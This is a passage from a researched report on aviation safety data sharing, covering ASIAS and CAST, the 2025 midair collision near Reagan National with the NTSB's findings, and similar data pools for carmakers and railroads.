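The data goes to MITRE, a nonprofit corporation that runs a research center for the FAA. Like NASA, MITRE neither competes with airlines nor penalizes them. Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how it will collect, store, use and pass on the data. MITRE de-identifies the data further, combines the airlines' records and adds other information, such as radar tracks and weather. For example, if recordings show aircraft descending too fast into an airport, the weather data may show that they had a strong tailwind.

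MITRE also has to make the records comparable. Airlines sort ASAP reports into different categories, so MITRE translates those categories into a common set and uses software to classify the reports consistently. The software also extracts locations, which pilots often mention only in the body of a report.

An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis of the pooled data. This makes it hard for an airline to use the data to study a particular rival.

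The board can order a *directed study* of a topic that participants care about. One such study examined ground-proximity warnings in Northern California after reports of false or overly cautious alerts increased. Analysts later used its findings to identify other places in the country where the warnings sounded often. ASIAS had completed seven directed studies by January 2013. It also continuously monitors known risks, looks for previously unidentified accident precursors, and measures whether earlier safety changes are working. Findings about airlines go to CAST, which decides whether industry or government should act.

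Airlines can also compare themselves with the pool. Suppose an airline has 30 unstable approaches per 1,000 and the pool's average is 20. The airline learns that it is doing worse than average, but not which competitors are doing better. It could search its own recordings for the reason, or raise the subject at Infoshare. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier that flies for American Airlines, reviewed ASIAS data every month, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), but the data PSA submitted took three to six months to appear. Airlines can still use data that old to follow a slow trend, but it arrives too late to warn other crews about a new hazard.

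### Membership and coverage

ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, according to the NTSB. They included 45 airlines, 15 helicopter organizations and more than 150 organizations from general aviation, which covers private and business flying. The program could draw on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, recordings from more than 32 million flights and FAA radar data from more than 120 million.

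The FAA's 99% coverage figure, which the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) repeated, counts all operations by participating airlines, whether or not ASIAS has recordings of them. In 2013 the same measure was 95%, but the pool had recordings from only about 41% of operations. Some airlines had no monitoring program, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60–75% of its data each month because it had too few mechanics to download it.

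MITRE considered the sample large enough to represent the industry but was more concerned about missing airlines and aircraft types. The pool had no recordings from some types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. If one of those types had a design fault, millions of recordings from other types would not reveal it.

Similar pools exist outside the United States. IATA collects flight data and incident reports from airlines around the world, removes identifying details and lets each airline compare itself with the rest. IATA has no power to regulate its contributors, unlike the FAA, which has a seat on the ASIAS board. Europe's Data4Safety is closer to the American model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency leads this voluntary partnership of airlines, manufacturers, national authorities and pilots' representatives. It operates alongside a European database to which national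 authorities must send incident reports by law.

### What the auditors found

Congress has twice ordered the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine ASIAS. Both audits found that ASIAS had grown rapidly but was slow to deliver what the FAA had promised.

The FAA wanted ASIAS to predict risks before they caused incidents. In 2013 it planned to add the necessary tools in stages through 2018, ending with the ability to estimate how likely each dangerous condition was. By the DOT Office of Inspector General's second audit, the FAA did not expect to finish integrating the tools until 2025. The auditors also found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis. A pool used mainly to answer its members' questions can miss hazards that nobody asks about, even if it is very good at confirming those they already suspect.

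The DOT Office of Inspector General pressed the FAA hardest on inspectors' access to the data. In 2013 the FAA did not let inspectors use the confidential data, saying that airlines had never supplied it for surveillance. The office surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74% of those who knew of ASIAS thought national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had said in 2009 that it would give trends to the staff who write inspectors' guidance in 2010, but it then postponed this to December 2015. In 2021 inspectors still had no access to national trends, although the FAA agreed to improve the data it gave them.

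The FAA's argument is a good reason to stop inspectors from searching an airline's reports for violations, because the airline might stop contributing if they did. It is a much weaker reason to withhold national trends from them, since the trends do not name any airline. If crews across the country were misreading a new departure procedure, an inspector who knew this could ask an airline whether its own crews were having trouble.

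Inspectors could use the non-confidential part of ASIAS, but most did not. They could get the same data from other FAA databases, and as of 2021 the FAA had not yet told them when ASIAS would be more useful.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a PSA jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. The controller asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant turning over the east bank of the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the same bank on a charted path called Route 4.

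The chart gave a maximum altitude of 200 feet for that part of the route. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. The controller relied on *visual separation*, in which one crew confirms that it can see the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The helicopter crew twice said they had the jet in sight. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

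In the following days and weeks, ASIAS analysts counted earlier encounters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 390 times a month. Many of these encounters may have been routine, but the radar data does not show whether the pilots could see each other and were keeping clear. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is roughly one in every 11,000 commercial takeoffs and landings, about 90 times as frequent as the one-in-a-million hazard in the calculation above, so analysts needed fewer than 10 million flights to find it.

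Other records also contained warnings. The table, based on the NTSB's figures, includes data from TCAS, a system on airliners that warns the crew of nearby traffic and, if a collision seems likely, tells them to climb or descend. Some of the records may describe the same event.

| Record | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Period | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 | Feb. 2020–Oct. 2024 | The pilots' own airlines, ASIAS |
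| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | Jan. 2011–Aug. 2023 | FAA air traffic organization, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 | Mar. 2013–Mar. 2024 | FAA air traffic organization, ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA's ASRS | 33 | 1988–2024 | Public |
| TCAS instructions to climb or descend, from airlines' recordings | 78 | 2021–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| FAA radar analysis, aircraft within 500 feet | 348 | Jan. 2018–Feb. 2025 | FAA air traffic organization |
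| Army near-miss reports | 0 | Oct. 2019–Feb. 2025 | Army |

Anyone could have read the reports to NASA. In April 2024 an airline pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, while landing from the opposite direction. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters flying up and down the river.

### Sharing, analysis and action

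The Army did not belong to ASIAS and had little data of its own to contribute. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund the program. FAA radar data shows that over 13 months, 523 helicopter flights used the part of Route 4 where the collision later happened, and 260 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy judged that Army safety staff would probably have noticed this if they had been analyzing such data. Army pilots could also have reported close calls, but those in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the previous year.

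Other helicopter operators did not know how often they had set off alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This is direct but limited evidence that better sharing would have reduced the risk. The controllers' union had agreements with 35 airlines to compare pilots' and controllers' reports, but none with a military operator.

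PSA belonged to ASIAS but still did not identify the danger. It could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other. It could see when TCAS had told crews to climb or descend, but TCAS does not give these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. The data therefore included no such instructions at the height where the collision happened. TCAS still issues milder traffic warnings there, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them.

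The airport had 13.9 TCAS instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so it looked better than average by that measure. This kind of comparison can mislead when the instrument stops working in the most dangerous place.

The FAA's air traffic organization had access to most of the records in the table, so poor sharing cannot explain why the FAA missed the problem. The organization's officials admitted at an NTSB hearing that they had overlooked the signs. The FAA used one radar system mainly to study efficiency and had not used it to count close encounters or altitude violations. Another system, built to flag risky encounters, flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the FAA's reviewers classified none as near midair collisions. According to Homendy, the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule rather than on how dangerous the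 encounter was.

The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not readily compare airports or track the number of encounters over time. ASIAS had access to the proximity data as well, but was not monitoring it. Its analysts produced the count of 15,214 soon after the crash, which suggests they could have done so earlier if someone had asked.

Some controllers at the airport had recognized the danger without pooled data. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. They made more proposals in later years, and members of the group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted them. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term only for hazards on the ground.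 The FAA's own rules required an annual review of the chart, but it could not produce evidence that anyone had done one.

The failure to act was probably the most serious, since the FAA controlled the route and had first received the controllers' proposal more than a decade before the crash. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* supports this ranking. Its probable cause includes the placement of the route, the failure to review the route and the available data, and the failure to act on recommendations, while poor data sharing and analysis among organizations is listed only as a contributing factor. It also cites the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots understood the errors in their altimeters.

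Better analysis might still have led to action. The controllers based their case on experience and a near collision, and managers would have found evidence of 390 close encounters a month harder to dismiss.

### How the FAA answered investigators

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that ASIAS gave the NTSB its first figures quickly, but that they conflicted with later estimates. The NTSB set up a group, which Price chaired, to establish what data existed and who had been using it.

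Confidentiality limited what the group could see. The NTSB's 2012 agreement with ASIAS covers only specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS board must approve each request, and the NTSB cannot publish what it receives without the board's consent. Investigators received only general summaries of the voluntary reports by airline pilots and controllers, which the FAA had prepared with an AI system that sorted the reports by topic. This is a drawback of the promises made to the people who wrote the reports, because an investigator who reads only a summary cannot check whether it left out an important detail.

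Those promises do not explain all the difficulties. Homendy told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information, sometimes after agreeing to, or had given incomplete answers. In January 2026 the FAA said it had completed an in-depth analysis of helicopter operations around the airport, but it had not given the analysis to the NTSB when the board finished its report. The analysis was the agency's own work rather than a pilot's confidential account. Some air traffic staff also feared retaliation, and spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

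### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations in its final report. Several concern data, and NTSB (2026) sets them out in letters to the FAA and the Army. It asked the FAA to:

- define a close encounter objectively, and publish a database of encounters and their locations
- notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a TCAS instruction while the data is still available
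- include outside organizations in safety management and data sharing at every air traffic facility, following an audit by the inspector general.

It asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots seldom report hazards.

ASIAS keeps its data secret so that airlines and pilots will keep contributing. That reason mostly does not apply to a public database of distances between aircraft, because the FAA can measure those distances with its own radar. A public count would also have let PSA, the Army and the pilots' union see the pattern without the ASIAS board's approval.

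The FAA took some steps before the final report. In March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts and restricted the use of two runways during certain helicopter flights. These changes went further than the NTSB had asked in an urgent recommendation. The FAA also used proximity data to look for conflicts on helicopter routes at other airports. It expects that merging its separate safety management systems will help it act faster on lessons from near misses. A single system could bring scattered data together, but it is less certain to make managers respond to controllers who propose a change.

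Congress spent much of 2026 trying to reconcile two bills, the Senate's ROTOR Act and the House's ALERT Act. By July the standoff had lasted for months (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" (Roll Call, 2026, *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks*). By mid-November negotiators had agreed on the rules for civilian aircraft but not for military aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

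The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced on December 7 that the four House and Senate committees involved had settled the remaining issues and reached a final agreement, which both chambers still had to pass. The bill would create an office to coordinate the FAA and the military, require safety reviews of helicopter routes, and have an expert panel evaluate the FAA's new safety management system.

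The bill's main requirement is that aircraft in busy airspace carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them. These aircraft already have to broadcast their position, using a system called ADS-B Out. The bill would also narrow the exemption that allowed the Army helicopter to fly without broadcasting. The NTSB concluded that a broadcast from the helicopter would not have helped Flight 5342, because the jet had no equipment to receive it. With both systems on board, pilots could see a nearby helicopter even if no analyst had noticed that helicopters often came too close.

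## From shared data to agreed changes

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which acts on ASIAS's findings, began ten years before ASIAS, in response to a run of crashes. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, writes in AeroSafety World (2007) that US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people.

In January 1997 the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association founded a group to coordinate their separate safety efforts, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. A month later a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and urged government and industry to plan it together. The FAA and NASA began working with the industry group. They then brought in the Defense Department and the main unions,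 believing the group could not be effective without them.

By 2007 the members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, associations of large and regional airlines, pilots' and controllers' unions, the FAA, NASA, and regulators from Canada and Europe. The flight attendants' union was only an observer. Industry and government each supply one co-chair.

Each CAST member sends a senior official who can commit the organization to specific actions. No one has to join or accept a particular change, but members expect one another to support what they have agreed on. They treat what others say in meetings as confidential and may not pass on sensitive data without its owner's consent. Proposals have to start from evidence about accidents or incidents.

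### From accidents to a short list

CAST began with US airline accidents from 1987 to 1996 that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft, and later extended the set to 2000. It sorted the accidents by type and started with the three types that had killed the most people. These were loss of control in flight, accidents during approach and landing, and *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realizing it.

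An analysis team studied each type of accident. The terrain team took ten well-documented crashes from several countries, wrote out each one as a sequence of events, and noted what people had done wrong or failed to do, including some problems the official investigators had not spelled out. It then proposed remedies for each problem, 106 in all. CAST calls these remedies interventions. The approach-and-landing team listed 192 and the loss-of-control team 292, far more than the industry could carry out.

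The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) describes how members cut down the list of 192. The analysis team had already rated most of the interventions from 0 to 6 for effectiveness in preventing the kind of accident it had studied. A second team rated their feasibility from 1 to 3, using six questions:

- Does the technology exist?
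- Can someone pay for it?
- Will it work in daily operations?
- Can the members finish it in time?
- Can they avoid a lengthy regulatory process?
- Will the public accept it?

The team averaged the ratings, changed some of them to reach consensus, and ranked the interventions by

priority = effectiveness × feasibility.

It had grouped the interventions into 20 projects, and it gave high priority to the 13 that had at least one intervention scoring 5.1 or more. Earlier work covered seven of those and one needed more research, which left five for CAST to approve.

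Multiplying the two ratings gives feasibility a lot of weight. A remedy with an effectiveness of 5 and the lowest feasibility, 1, scores 5 and misses the cutoff, while one with an effectiveness of 2 and the highest feasibility, 3, scores 6 and passes. The fifth question also counts against any remedy that needs a new federal rule. CAST partly made up for this by treating promising long-term ideas as research projects, whatever their score.

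A permanent measurement team then compares the surviving projects by how much risk they would remove and what they would cost. It gives each past accident a severity *s* and estimates the fraction *e* of that accident's risk that a project would eliminate. In its simplest form, the calculation is

share of risk removed = sum of (*s* × *e*) ÷ sum of *s*.

A project that CAST adopts becomes a *safety enhancement*, with a plan that sets out who will do what, by when and at what cost. One organization oversees the whole project, and others lead individual tasks and report their progress to it.

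### Terrain warnings as an example

CAST's Safety Enhancement 1 was the terrain awareness and warning system. Airliners had carried a simpler ground-proximity alarm since 1974, but the new system also monitored the terrain ahead, so it could warn a crew about a mountain much earlier. Two studies for the FAA found that the new system could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they examined (Potter, 2006, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*).

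CAST rated the project high priority. The ratings here are invented to show how the scoring might have worked. Technology gets a 3 because the FAA had certified the equipment in 1997. Daily operations and public acceptance also get a 3 each, cost and schedule get a 2 each, and regulation gets a 1 because the plan called for a new rule. The average is 14 ÷ 6, or 2.33. Multiplying that by an effectiveness rating of 5 gives a score of 11.7, more than twice the cutoff.

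Real figures are available for the next step. CAST measures severity by the proportion of people aboard who died, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills half counts as 0.5. By this measure, US airlines lost the equivalent of 43.9 full aircraft from 1987 to 2000, and flight into terrain accounted for 8.54 of them, according to ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*. If the equipment prevents 95% of such losses, it removes

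0.95 × 8.54 ÷ 43.9 = 18%

of the total risk. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) put the cost through 2008 at $328.3 million. At the old rate of losses, a fully equipped fleet would avoid about six total losses in ten years, at roughly $57 million each. That is a bargain if each aircraft carries 100 people.

The plan made the FAA responsible for writing a rule, manufacturers for fitting the equipment to new aircraft, and airlines for adding it to old ones. The members would track the share of the fleet with the equipment and the rate of crashes into terrain, which they wanted to bring to zero.

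The FAA issued the rule in March 2000 and gave operators until March 2005 to comply. In May 2006 Potter reported to CAST that no US-registered airplane with the equipment had ever flown into terrain. The 14 months since the deadline are weak evidence by themselves, because US airlines had 11 such accidents in the 14 years to 2000, and at that rate there was about a 40% chance of having none in 14 months. But many airlines had installed the equipment years before they had to, which makes the clean record more convincing.

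CAST later adopted two more enhancements to reduce the equipment's false warnings, which ASIAS had studied. The FAA says that reports of these warnings then fell.

### What the 83% measures

The White House commission had asked for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate. The FAA reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the two figures can't be compared directly, because the fatal accident rate counts a crash that kills one passenger the same as one that kills 200. In 2000 the GAO found that the FAA, the Department of Transportation and the joint safety program had not agreed on how to measure progress.

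The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) later settled on *fatality risk*, the number of full planeloads lost divided by the number of flights. From 1987 to 2000, the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads was lost in 118 million flights, or one for every 2.7 million flights. Fatality risk is a better guide to a passenger's chance of dying, but it can fall much faster than the number of accidents. The table combines ICAO's figures with CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023). Both periods include 2000.

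| US airlines | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 | Change in yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft | 77 | 65 | −49% |
| Full planeloads lost | 43.9 | 13.9 | −81% |

Matthews gives a lower figure than the FAA's 83%, writing that risk had fallen 73% by the end of fiscal 2007, "a hair short" of the goal. The two figures probably measure different things. The 73% comes from CAST's measurement team, which estimated how much of the risk in past accidents CAST's changes would have removed. That estimate depends on members' own ratings of their projects and on future accidents resembling past ones. The 83% appears to be the actual fall in risk, which CAST tracks with a five-year moving average.

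Either way, there were few accidents to measure. US airlines had nine fatal accidents that killed 508 people in roughly the decade before 2010, according to Aviation Week's *Improved U.S. Air Safety Makes Latest FAA Review More Challenging*. More than half of those people died in one crash, at Belle Harbor, New York, in 2001.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain this makes the percentage. At 10 million flights a year, the 1987–2000 rate implies a loss of 18.6 planeloads in five years. An 83% fall would leave about three. One more total loss would make the fall 78%, and one fewer would make it 88%. If we treat the three as random, independent crashes, the 95% range for the underlying improvement is about 53% to 97%. Flying almost certainly became much safer, but we can't tell from the data whether the improvement was 83% or 70%.

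The choice of years also made the fall look larger. The five-year average ending in 1998 includes most of the crashes that led to CAST's creation, a series Matthews himself calls unusual, so some of the later fall was probably a return to normal. The comparison ends in 2008, the year before a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard.

### How much credit CAST deserves

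Official accounts differ on how much of the fall to credit to CAST. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements* attributes the whole 83% to the team's enhancements. The FAA's 2016 summary of its safety programs does the same in one passage, but in another credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The broader explanation is easier to defend, although its categories overlap, since CAST's first enhancement was partly a regulation and partly equipment for new aircraft.

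Terrain warning equipment shows why the credit is hard to divide. The NTSB called for it in 1996, after the American Airlines crash near Cali. The FAA proposed its rule in August 1998, three months before CAST received its terrain team's analysis. According to CAST's 1999 plan, Boeing and Airbus were already fitting the equipment as standard, and the large airlines had started installing it voluntarily. CAST gave these efforts a common plan and someone to track them, but most of the aircraft would probably have got the equipment without CAST.

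The timing of the improvement raises a similar doubt. US airlines averaged 0.051 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures over the three years to 1999. The average fell to 0.026 over the three years to 2002, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2005 Performance and Accountability Report*. Yet the GAO found that by April 2000 the program had begun to carry out changes for only two of its six airline safety problems. The accident rate had therefore roughly halved before most of CAST's changes could have had much effect. Chance may also explain part of the fall, which amounts to only two or three accidents a year.

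Other countries have also become safer. IATA puts the worldwide fatality risk for 2021–2025 at 0.12 per million flights, a third of the US level of 0.37 in 1987–2000. Airlines everywhere buy the same new aircraft, so much of this improvement would have reached the United States anyway. US airlines still did better than the world average. At 10 million flights a year, their 13.9 planeloads from 2000 to 2022 come to about 0.06 per million flights.

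CAST does not deserve credit for that whole difference, because rich countries had safer airlines to begin with. The other countries also don't show what would have happened without CAST, because European regulators belonged to it and ran a similar program of their own, and by 2007 China had committed to 27 of CAST's enhancements.

CAST's work could be worthwhile even if it deserves only a small part of the credit. Matthews gives the plan's cost as $540 million over 13 years and the estimated saving in accident costs as more than $670 million a year. If CAST's changes produced only a tenth of that saving, they would still repay their cost within the 13 years.

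### The goal for 2025

CAST next aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. Neither CAST nor the FAA appears to have published a final result, and accidents are now so rare that a result would mean little. In the five years to 2010, two passenger-flight crashes killed everyone or nearly everyone aboard: Comair's at Lexington and Colgan's near Buffalo. In the five years to 2025 there was one, the collision near Washington. That is a fall of about half, but one more crash would have meant no fall at all. CAST also counts cargo flights, and including them could change the result.

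The Department of Transportation has a separate target of no more than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people aboard. The rate was 0.0 in fiscal 2024, according to the department's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* (2025). US airlines carry about a billion people a year, so the 64 deaths aboard the jet near Washington would have raised the 2025 rate to about 6.4, putting the department over its target because of one accident.

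CAST and the teams for private flying, helicopters and drones are now part of a larger body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. According to SKYbrary's *USAST Newsfeed*, CAST had convened nearly 100 experts, who recommended that these teams coordinate more closely and wanted hazards dealt with sooner after they were identified. A shared registry now collects hazards that affect several kinds of flying, as the conflict between helicopters and airliners near Washington did.

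### Consensus and regulation

CAST can be slow because it needs agreement. It set up a turbulence team in late 1999, but the resulting projects did not start until 2003. Regulation can take even longer. The FAA's terrain rule took effect for existing aircraft almost seven years after the agency proposed it, while the large airlines expected to finish their voluntary program in 2003.

A more serious objection is that the companies paying for a change help decide whether it is worth the money. Matthews writes that the measures CAST left unfunded had "prohibitive costs" and would have added little safety. That may well be right, but airlines and manufacturers had a financial interest in reaching that conclusion. Consensus also lets any important member hold up a proposal, and because the discussions are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

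Such a group can choose an easy target, as the parallel program for private flying did. The commissions had proposed an 80% cut there too, but the program set a target of 350 fatal accidents in 2007, compared with 354 in 1999. The GAO complained that the interim goal of 379 a year would have allowed accidents to increase by 7%.

Defenders of consensus reply that members carry out changes they have helped to choose. By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects and was working on the other 25. This is a good record for a voluntary body, although finishing a project doesn't prove that it prevented accidents. In 2000 the GAO found that only one of the five teams then carrying out changes had a way to measure whether the changes worked.

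FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identifies, and may watch it more closely if it has not. But the airline can consider a risk and still reject the safety enhancement that CAST recommends for it. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) acknowledges that companies have "wide discretion" over whether to adopt enhancements. It also proposes to keep secret which companies have adopted them, so passengers could not check whether members keep their promises.

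Pilot training is one area where voluntary measures fell short. In 2001 CAST approved a project for airlines to train crews to recover from *upsets*, in which an aircraft pitches or rolls far beyond its normal range. Eight years later the Colgan crew lost control on approach to Buffalo. The FAA then required stricter pilot qualifications and better training. In an FAA announcement, its administrator, Michael Huerta, called the new rules major steps and described voluntary initiatives as additions to them.

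From the start, CAST's members wanted a rule requiring terrain warning equipment. The large airlines' voluntary program would cover about 4,300 aircraft, more than 90% of the US airline fleet. The remaining operators included small companies for which the equipment was a heavier burden, and CAST warned in its plan that competing interests might delay the rule. If the last 10% of aircraft had gone without the equipment, at least a tenth of the risk would have remained, and more if those aircraft flew to more difficult airports. The FAA's rule covered the remaining airline aircraft, along with private turbine airplanes with six or more passenger seats. It also helped the airlines that had already paid for the equipment, because their competitors could no longer save money by doing without it.

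## Copies of the aviation model in other industries

Several industries have copied aviation's way of sharing safety information. Connell lists versions of NASA's aviation reporting system in 12 other countries, and one for American firefighters. Carmakers, railroads and hospitals are more informative examples because each changed the model in a different way.

### Carmakers

Carmakers advertise safety, and buyers can compare cars using crash-test ratings from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. In May 2026 Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla's Model Y was the first vehicle to pass the agency's new tests of driver-assistance systems. Savage argues that airlines don't compete on safety because passengers can't see the difference. This explanation therefore applies much less to cars.

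Rival carmakers pool safety data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), formed in 2018. Several of them had begun discussing with NHTSA in 2017 how to adapt ASIAS, the airlines' data pool. MITRE, which also runs ASIAS, holds the data. NHTSA and each carmaker have one vote each, and all must agree before PARTS acts, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. The Department of Transportation pays all of the partnership's costs. Members share data on the understanding that it is "never used for competitive advantage" (MITRE, 2025).

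The carmakers that were members in 2021 accounted for about 70% of US sales in 2019, according to MITRE. Thirteen carmakers, including Tesla and Volkswagen, have now contributed data, and the participants sell about 90% of new vehicles in the country.

The main difference from ASIAS is the data that members share. An airline's records can show its own crews making mistakes, whereas carmakers mostly give MITRE build records, which list the driver-assistance features each car had when it left the factory. NHTSA and the state of Michigan supply the crash data, which comes from police reports. MITRE matches the build records to the crash data by vehicle identification number. It studies a class of vehicle, such as small SUVs, only if at least three carmakers have models in it, so that no one can trace a result to one company. Each carmaker can then compare its own cars with the combined figures.

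The largest study, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), covered 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. PARTS did not know how far most of the cars had been driven, so it used a substitute for exposure. Automatic emergency braking should prevent a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but should make little difference to how often another vehicle hits it from behind. PARTS therefore compared the ratio of these two kinds of crash in cars with and without the feature:

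(115,248 ÷ 364,432) ÷ (467,649 ÷ 618,350) = 0.42.

On these raw figures, braking systems cut such crashes by 58%. But cars with the feature tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. After adjusting for model year, weather, the driver's age and other factors, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49%.

| Feature | Crash it should prevent | Vehicles in such crashes, with and without the feature | Reduction (95% range) |
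|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 115,248 and 467,649 | 49% (48 to 50%) |
| Braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 4,168 and 12,883 | 9% (3 to 14%) |
| Lane departure warning only | Running off the road | 20,530 and 133,761 | 2% (−1 to 5%) |
| Warning plus steering to stay in lane | Running off the road | 31,408 and 133,761 | 5% (3 to 8%) |
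| Both, plus steering to the center of the lane | Running off the road | 17,819 and 133,761 | 4% (1 to 8%) |

The pedestrian result shows what pooling can add. PARTS found no clear effect in its 2022 study, which had about a third as much data. A carmaker with a ninth of the 2025 data would have had a range about three times as wide and could not have ruled out that the feature had no effect. Pooling mattered less for ordinary emergency braking, where other researchers had already found similar effects.

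A later study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that emergency braking reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%. It estimated that pedestrian braking reduced fatal and serious crashes by 10%, but there were too few such crashes to be sure of any effect.

Nine carmakers have also shared actual mileage for 8.6 million vehicles. For PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), each supplied odometer readings for one small SUV and one pickup, taken at dealer visits or sent by the vehicles. Vehicles with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 91 times per billion miles, compared with 220 times for those without it. After adjustment, the reduction was 50%, compared with 48% using the substitute method on the same vehicles. PARTS also found yearly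 mileage accurate enough for this kind of work, so carmakers would not have to share sensitive records of individual trips.

The most recent study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for weaknesses the systems share, which is closer to what ASIAS does. It examined 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead. Cars with emergency braking were overrepresented in those involving older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with people aged 15 to 19. PARTS treats these findings as leads for engineers to investigate, because it could not tell whether the systems were switched on or working at the time.

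All these percentages measure the equipment, not PARTS, and it isn't known whether the partnership itself has prevented any crashes. The data is also old by the time results are published. The study published in August 2026 used crashes only up to September 2023.

Anonymity also disadvantages buyers. PARTS found that emergency braking prevented fewer crashes in models that had failed a government braking test, but it did not name those models. A carmaker whose emergency braking works poorly can see that it is below average without its customers finding out. The unanimity rule could also let a member block an embarrassing study. Still, the members published some unwelcome findings, such as that lane departure warnings alone had a negligible effect and that emergency braking worked less well in full-size pickups, which several of them sell.

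### Railroads

In 2002 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, noticed that accidents caused by human error had stopped declining much. By its own account, it decided to try a method that had worked for airlines and other industries, which led to the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific started the first pilot programs in 2007, and New Jersey Transit and Amtrak followed.

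C3RS combines features of two aviation programs, ASRS and ASAP. A railroad worker sends a confidential report to an outside body, as aviation workers do in ASRS. That body may interview the worker and then removes identifying details. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics first filled this role. In May 2010, NASA signed an agreement with the FRA to take part, and it now runs the system. A peer review team at each railroad, with members from labor, management and the FRA, then studies the report, as a joint committee does in ASAP. The team looks for the underlying cause and recommends a correction to the railroad's managers.

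GAO found that only 23 of nearly 800 railroads were taking part as of August 2022. Many of the 23 were passenger lines, and none of the seven largest freight railroads belonged, although two of them had run the first pilots.

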